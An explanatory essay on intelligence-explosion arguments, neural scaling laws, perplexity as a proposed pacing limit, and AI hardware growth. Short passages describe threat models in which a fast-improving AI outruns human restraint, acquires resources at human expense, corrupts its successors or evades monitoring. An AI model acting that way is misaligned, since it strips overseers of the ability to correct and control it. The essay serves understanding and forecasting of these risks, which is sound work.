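# Arguments about intelligence explosion, hardware scaling and alignment difficulty

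## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems, those design still better ones, and machine ability ends up far beyond human ability. The idea matters in AI safety mainly because, if abilities grew very fast, people might have little time to check whether a system was aligned and correct it if it was not. An aligned system pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover.

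Nobody knows whether such a process can happen. It depends on how much further improvement each improvement in AI makes possible. Researchers have looked for evidence in trends linking computing power to AI performance, in the evolution of the human brain, and in the pace of AI research now that AI does part of the work.

### Good's argument

The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The argument has the following steps.

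1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers too, and could repeat the step.
5. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

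Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left the fourth step implicit. The first three are hard to fault, because if people could design the first such machine, a better designer than any person should be able to design a better one. The conclusion is the weak point because "better" doesn't specify an amount. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more able than itself, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine improves on its designer and the sequence never ends, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more able than the first. If the gains stayed at 10 per cent, the fiftieth successor would be over a hundred times as able. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. An explosion requires a further premise, that a better designer yields an improvement large enough to keep the loop going.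 Good didn't state this premise and wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later examined this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He uses the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Economists have since described how the premise could fail. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or self-improvement may be held up by some input that AI cannot supply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the second objection to Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

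Good had a hunch that supported the premise. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make brains the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, but he gave no calculation. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. That prediction failed, which is a reason not to rely on his hunches, but it does not refute the argument, which is conditional on the machine existing.

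### The fission pile

Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear reactor to frame the question in numbers. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction in a stack of uranium and graphite. In this reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

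Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team held k down with rods that absorbed neutrons, then drew the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the final pull of twelve inches it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes, until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. An earlier telling of the story, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky 2008), compares the k of 1.0006 in that reaction with a k of 0.9994, at which nothing much would have happened.

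The speed of the reaction also depended on how long each round of fission lasted. At a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds, whatever their length. Fermi's rounds were slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until they arrived. Had the prompt neutrons alone given a k of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Ord calls the time an AI feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its "generation time", partly by analogy with chain reactions.

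Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the two cases do differ. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a mind. Fission repeats the same event, whereas Yudkowsky concedes that an AI has to invent a new improvement each time, so k for AI could only be an average, and it could drift downwards as the easy improvements run out. The mathematics also differs, because a reaction with a fixed k and a fixed generation time grows exponentially, at a steady percentage rate, even if k is large. For the growth rate itself to keep rising, k has to go up or the generation time has to come down.

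### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

With these reservations, Yudkowsky sorts opinion about AI into three cases.

In the first scenario, k is less than 1 and the process dies out. Many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests work in improving itself gets back only the logarithm of that amount. An investment of 1,000 units returns 6.908, using the natural logarithm. Adding those to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 6.915, where it stays. In that world, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one, and AI would not be worth its cost for most skilled work. Chess lends this scenario some support, since a program needs exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But an equal gain in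 Elo means an equal change in the odds of winning, and whether that is a small return depends on what winning is worth. Chess software had also improved much faster than chess hardware in the years before Yudkowsky wrote.

With k near 1, growth is steady. Clever people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, there is no reason to expect a different pattern when machines do the thinking instead of people, and any single AI is small compared with an economy of billions of people. As AI gets cheaper, it takes over more of the world's mental work, and growth gradually speeds up. Growth might still become very fast, with the economy doubling in between a month and a year.

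In the explosive case, k is well above 1 and each round of improvement is short enough for the gains to build up quickly. People have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky also takes the evolution of the human brain as evidence of high returns. The first system to pass the threshold would rewrite its software or acquire more servers, without waiting for a new chip factory, and by the time those gains ran out it could invent new technology. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI then solves protein structure prediction and builds molecular machines. The protein example is now dated, because AlphaFold, a specialised system, largely solved that problem in 2020 without an intelligence explosion.

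### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The second case is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 in blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Hanson imagined a company that privately uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which tried something similar and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video-conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced hardly anyone. Hanson argued that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community, so growth should spread over an economy. Yudkowsky answered that science accumulates, but the brain that does the science has stayed the same since before farming, whereas an AI able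 to redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. He argued that its growth would be either flat or explosive. Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, grants that this ability would be new. He replies that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth has risen suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson himself calls this record "useful if weak". The two disagreed about whether one small project could outgrow everybody else, not simply about speed, since Hanson also thought that an economy run on machine minds might double in months.

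### Compute, efficiency and the loop

Developers now build AI systems by training them, which means running a very large calculation over a very large body of data. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Progress also comes from better methods, which reach the same performance with less training compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute that takes. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient has thirty times the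 effective compute.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the research that produces its successors. Ord applies the term whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or soon stop. In this sense it has already begun. AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which takes up most of the running time of modern AI, and it helps write the code for new systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" or "slow" refers to how long that takes.

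AI research can be automated or accelerated without an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could automate its research by having AI do the work its human researchers used to do, and progress could still slow because the remaining problems are harder. Acceleration may also happen only once. If AI tools double the pace of research and then get no better, progress continues at twice the old rate. A company can also accelerate its research without the loop, by hiring people or buying chips.

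Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter condition because it requires AI progress to keep speeding up even if human labour and physical compute stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as the threshold to watch, but warn that a system can cross it and then fall back. Such a "growth spurt" ends when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

Singular growth is stricter still, since its formula would reach infinity at a finite date. If AI ability doubles in twelve months and each later doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. If the second doubling instead takes a half of twelve months, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, growth still outpaces every exponential, but the total time has no upper limit, so ability never becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity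 to become infinite; a singular formula is useful only until it breaks down. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for singular growth. Good's own definition requires only a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to leave human ability far behind.

### Evidence about k, and its bearing on alignment

For AI, k stands for several linked effects. More capable AI gets more research done, the research raises algorithmic efficiency, and the greater efficiency makes AI more capable. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these effects multiply, so weakness in any one of them weakens the whole feedback loop.

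Work on scaling bears on the last link because it measures how much performance a developer gains from more effective compute. Hardware trends indicate how much of the growth in effective compute can come from chips, and for how long. The evolution of the brain shows how much ability came from changes in the design of minds. It is indirect evidence at best, because natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved, so there was no feedback loop. Measurements of AI research come closest to measuring k. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that each additional point on a combined benchmark score raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, while a self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 per cent. They also think that the gain per point has been rising.

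Good linked the intelligence explosion to alignment from the start. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky and Ord both end their quotations before that proviso, but both discuss the worry behind it. If k is low or the generation time is long, developers can study one system's faults before a much stronger one exists. If k is high and the generation time is short, Yudkowsky expects that plans which rely on humans noticing trouble and restraining the AI would fail in the long run. He also expects that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could largely decide what happens afterwards. Ord lists dangers that don't require a single runaway machine. Abilities could advance faster than safety research inside the same company, and larger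 jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. An unaligned AI working on its successors could also corrupt all of them.

A high k does not by itself make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky holds that a very capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources, at human expense if necessary. He thinks a sudden takeoff could be good or bad, depending on whether the system's designers solved alignment beforehand. Predicting disaster requires a separate argument about what goals training produces. Someone could accept everything above about k and reject that argument, or expect k to stay below 1 and still fear misaligned AI.

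## Do scaling laws hold beyond the systems they were measured on?

A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates an AI system's performance to its size, training data or compute. In the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, it describes how performance depends on effective compute. Researchers fit these curves to systems they have been able to train, but the intelligence explosion argument is about systems that nobody has built yet. The curves have predicted the performance of larger models of the same kind well. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time follow different curves, which researchers have tested over much shorter ranges. For learners with a different design, the curve seems to keep its general shape, but its fitted numbers change.

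### The law for pretraining

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss fell as a power law in compute, data and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

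L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the middle term by 10^0.34, or 2.19, which leaves 46 per cent of it. Multiplying the data by ten leaves 52 per cent of the last term. For Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the formula, N was 70 billion and D was 1.4 trillion. The two terms are then 0.083 and 0.163, and the loss is 1.94. Raising both N and D tenfold takes about a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss by only 6 per cent, to 1.81. But the part of the loss above E halves, and it would halve again with another hundredfold increase in compute.

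### Larger models and the supply of text

The 2020 curves had the right general shape, but they wrongly implied that a developer with more compute should use most of it to add parameters. DeepMind's Gopher fitted that pattern, with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher, beat it across a wide range of tasks.

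The best evidence for extrapolation comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constants in the scaling law are less certain than its shape. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues refitted DeepMind's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got an E of 1.82 and a β of 0.37. With that β, ten times the data leaves 43 per cent of the data term, compared with 52 per cent in DeepMind's fit. E is especially uncertain because it describes an infinite model, which no one can train.

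Developers may run out of text before the formula fails. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. That stock is large enough for two tenfold increases over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, but not a third. Repeating text helps a little. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff, Alexander Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes eventually fell to nothing.

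But the formula treats all tokens alike, and developers have learned to choose and produce better ones. The research group Epoch AI argues that most recent gains in training efficiency may have come from better data, through filtering, synthetic text and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the original training compute. These methods loosen the limit but don't remove it, because distillation requires an existing stronger model. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so better data can't be the whole explanation.

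### Why the loss follows a power law

If researchers knew why the power law arises, they could say where it should end. There are three main theories.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), derive a scaling law from the geometry of the data. If the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, a network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N pieces, each of width N^(−1/d), and draw a flat approximation within each piece. The error grows as the square of the width and the loss as the square of the error, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). On this theory the exponent depends on the data, so a different network design that approximates in the same way should have the same exponent. The law stops holding when the pieces are finer than the training data can distinguish. The theory is hard to check on language because measured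 exponents imply very different dimensions for text. An α of 0.34 implies about 12, while the 0.076 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted no floor E, implies about 53.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues, treats a model's knowledge as a list of separate skills, learned in order of how often they are needed to predict text. If the frequency of the k-th skill falls as k^−(1+α), the loss remaining after n skills are learned falls as n^−α. The number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, so the parameter exponent is α. A skill must also appear some minimum number of times in the data to be learned, which makes the data exponent α/(1+α). If α is 0.34, the data exponent is 0.25, fairly close to Hoffmann's 0.28 but well below the 0.37 in the refit. In this account, the loss stops falling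 once the model has learned every useful skill, and the curve carries over to a new domain only to the extent that the domain needs the same skills. Single abilities can also appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly.

The newest theory explains scaling laws by how networks store features. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the features overlap and interfere. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that the loss therefore falls roughly as 1/m when superposition is strong, almost regardless of how common each feature is. If a model's depth grows along with its width, N grows as the cube of m, so the exponent for N is a third, close to 0.34. This law should break once a model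 is wide enough to give every feature its own direction.

All three theories can produce an exponent near the measured one, so a good fit doesn't show which is right. They also explain only prediction loss and give no direct reason to expect the same curve in reinforcement learning.

### Other kinds of learner

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). Better model designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent, which is consistent with the geometric theory.

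*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later found otherwise. It compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the Transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale because its scaling curve was steeper. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from this and later changes exceeds 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower.

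A scaling law measured on one design therefore poorly predicts how another will scale. Someone who fitted only LSTMs in 2016 would have been far too pessimistic about language models. A future design could have an even steeper curve, but we can't predict one from the current curves. Brains are even less comparable, because neuron counts across species relate brain size to anatomy, not to prediction error.

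### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Until recently, RL took little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI then raised its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

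Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a law. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers and kept 1,000 problems aside. Every 100 steps they had the model try each of those problems 16 times and recorded its pass rate, R. It followed an S-shaped curve in compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. With B at 2, about the value they report for their best recipe in one comparison, a run has made 80 per cent of its gain at twice C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times C_mid. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. This is impressive, but it extrapolates compute by a factor of two,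 compared with a factor of ten thousand for the prediction of GPT-4's loss.

The limit A moved whenever the training recipe changed, so it is not a fixed limit on what RL can do. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and longer reasoning and larger batches also raised it. A larger model overtook the small one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Some flattening is also inevitable, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. The curve describes one model on one set of problems, and a developer who reaches the top can move to harder problems.

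Whether the gains spread to other tasks is less certain. In the same study, runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems while stalling on outside benchmarks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues then fitted curves to early training results. How well the curves predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the domain tested.

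Their explanation is that RL mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Across 240 questions, training cut the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at that question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original could not produce it. If the explanation is right, the trained model should do better than the original on tasks where the favoured strategies work and worse on tasks where they don't.

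### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer can also use more compute when the model is running, by letting it reason for longer or try several times. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 per cent of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles at a low-compute setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute, François Chollet reported for the ARC Prize. The extra compute about halved the failures. OpenAI had plotted similar results for o1 as a nearly straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. A line like that means each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. Many readers found such charts more exciting than they should have, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*.

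Repeated attempts also have a limit. On BoxNet, a planning task in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the original Qwen model succeeded on 3.8 per cent of attempts and solved 34 per cent of problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. If its chance of success had been 3.8 per cent on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them, so its chance on most problems must have been far lower, perhaps zero. RL raised the two figures to 9.9 and 51 per cent. More often, though, especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts.

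Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues constructed tasks, such as simple counting questions with distracting details, on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025).

If AI has improved mainly because developers pay more for each answer, progress will stop when the price becomes too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that explanation. A commenter there suggests testing it by checking whether the cost of a task doubles faster than the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

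### From loss to ability

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we could not be sure what a model can do. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens need no rare skill. If a skill matters for one token in a million and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5, the average falls by 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a graph.

Many tasks also require every step in a chain to be right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a chain of twenty steps correctly 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring of this sort. Their argument makes the leaps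 somewhat less mysterious, but most of the practical difficulty remains, because a program that is almost correct may still not run.

Researchers therefore measure ability directly, but a single test becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the realistic maximum at about 93 per cent because some of the questions contain errors.

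The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, even when models have not taken the same tests. The unit is a convention, so a ten-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of intelligence. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in one of them.

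METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with a more natural unit, the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to a model's success rate against that time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of one half. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. The model is expected to succeed at half the tasks that take a person that long, though it need not work for that long itself.

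METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizeable share of compute and developers could no longer multiply RL compute cheaply. Commenters noticed that the horizon for 80 per cent success had risen more slowly than the one for 50 per cent, and suspected noise in the latest scores. Test results can also overstate usefulness. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 check found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written software changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

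### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the gap between loss and ability became a policy question. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is usually expressed as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so with natural logarithms a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and suggested "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

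The loss curve can be extended beyond the point where anyone understands what a given loss means for ability. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but admits, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), that he does not know what they will be.

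Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to parameters and data, not dates. Without knowing how much compute each model used, no one outside OpenAI can tell whether larger training runs or better methods caused the faster decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small, but doubts that this explains the change.

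Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through RL and reasoning. This was the main theme of the reply from Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists: loss misses the gains from RL, developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and a cap would push them towards RL, which may be more dangerous.

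The examples in Kaplan's reply illustrate the first drawback. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes private benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

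o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

Four models are too few to show how much of overall progress loss fails to reflect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a better estimate by comparing reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equally good pretraining, the ECI still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. By that estimate, loss accounts for about half of progress. Ivanov is unsure that this applies to closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity would at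 most halve the speed of progress.

Comparing perplexity across laboratories is even harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the perplexity per token without making the model better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model manipulated so that it never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still support limiting perplexity as one limit among several, and think a third party could build a shared test set without much trouble. Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

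### Are these already diminishing returns?

A sceptic could accept all these curves and argue that they refute the idea of an explosion. If developers must multiply their compute to get each equal improvement, returns are already diminishing, much as in Yudkowsky's first scenario, where returns grew only with the logarithm of investment.

Returns to compute diminish when output is measured by loss, but not necessarily on other measures. On Hoffmann's formula, a tenfold increase in effective compute from Chinchilla's level, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the loss by about 4 per cent and removes 29 per cent of the loss above the floor E. Before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew a little over threefold a year, while effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grew roughly tenfold. So the same tenfold increase went with tasks about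 three times as long. Physical compute alone grew three- to fourfold a year, so task length was roughly proportional to it, but this comparison overstates the effect of compute because better methods also contributed.

The loop depends on how useful a model is to a laboratory, which none of these units measures. A model that completes tasks three times as long might be far more than three times as useful if it can then take over a whole research project, or barely more useful if the laboratory is waiting for chips. People also supplied the growing inputs behind these curves, with money raised from investors and customers, so the sceptic is right that the steady progress is no evidence that AI could keep the inputs growing by itself.

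## How much further can computing hardware grow?

Companies have increased the compute behind AI by buying more and better chips each year. That growth can continue for years, but it will probably slow unless AI makes the economy rich enough to pay for more. Physics allows far more efficient chips than today's. People disagree about how much of that improvement engineers can achieve, and they argue about it by comparing chips with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

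### Growth in late 2026

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures chips against Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, which real workloads seldom reach, by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The AI chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier, a doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in sales figures. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, has grown faster because newer chips suit that work better. It grew 4.6-fold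 in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI lists for that date, should have 3.7 million. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so there is little time for an unannounced site to reach 6 million by then.

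Sales of AI computing power are growing because companies are spending more and because each dollar buys more performance. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, these increases would multiply the computing power sold by 2.5 a year (1.70 × 1.49), which is the growth rate Epoch AI measured. The match is rough because capital spending also covers buildings and power equipment, but it suggests that more than half of the growth comes from spending. If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each quarter would take 1.7 years to double instead of nine months.

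### Money, parts and power

Companies will find it hard to keep raising spending at that rate. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. In June, it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

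The leading developers have been growing faster than the market by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 per cent and kept quadrupling while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, they would have 80 per cent in just over three years. After that they could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year, assuming chips improve by 49 per cent a year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect a slowdown to stop progress, since even flat spending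 keeps adding chips to the stock.

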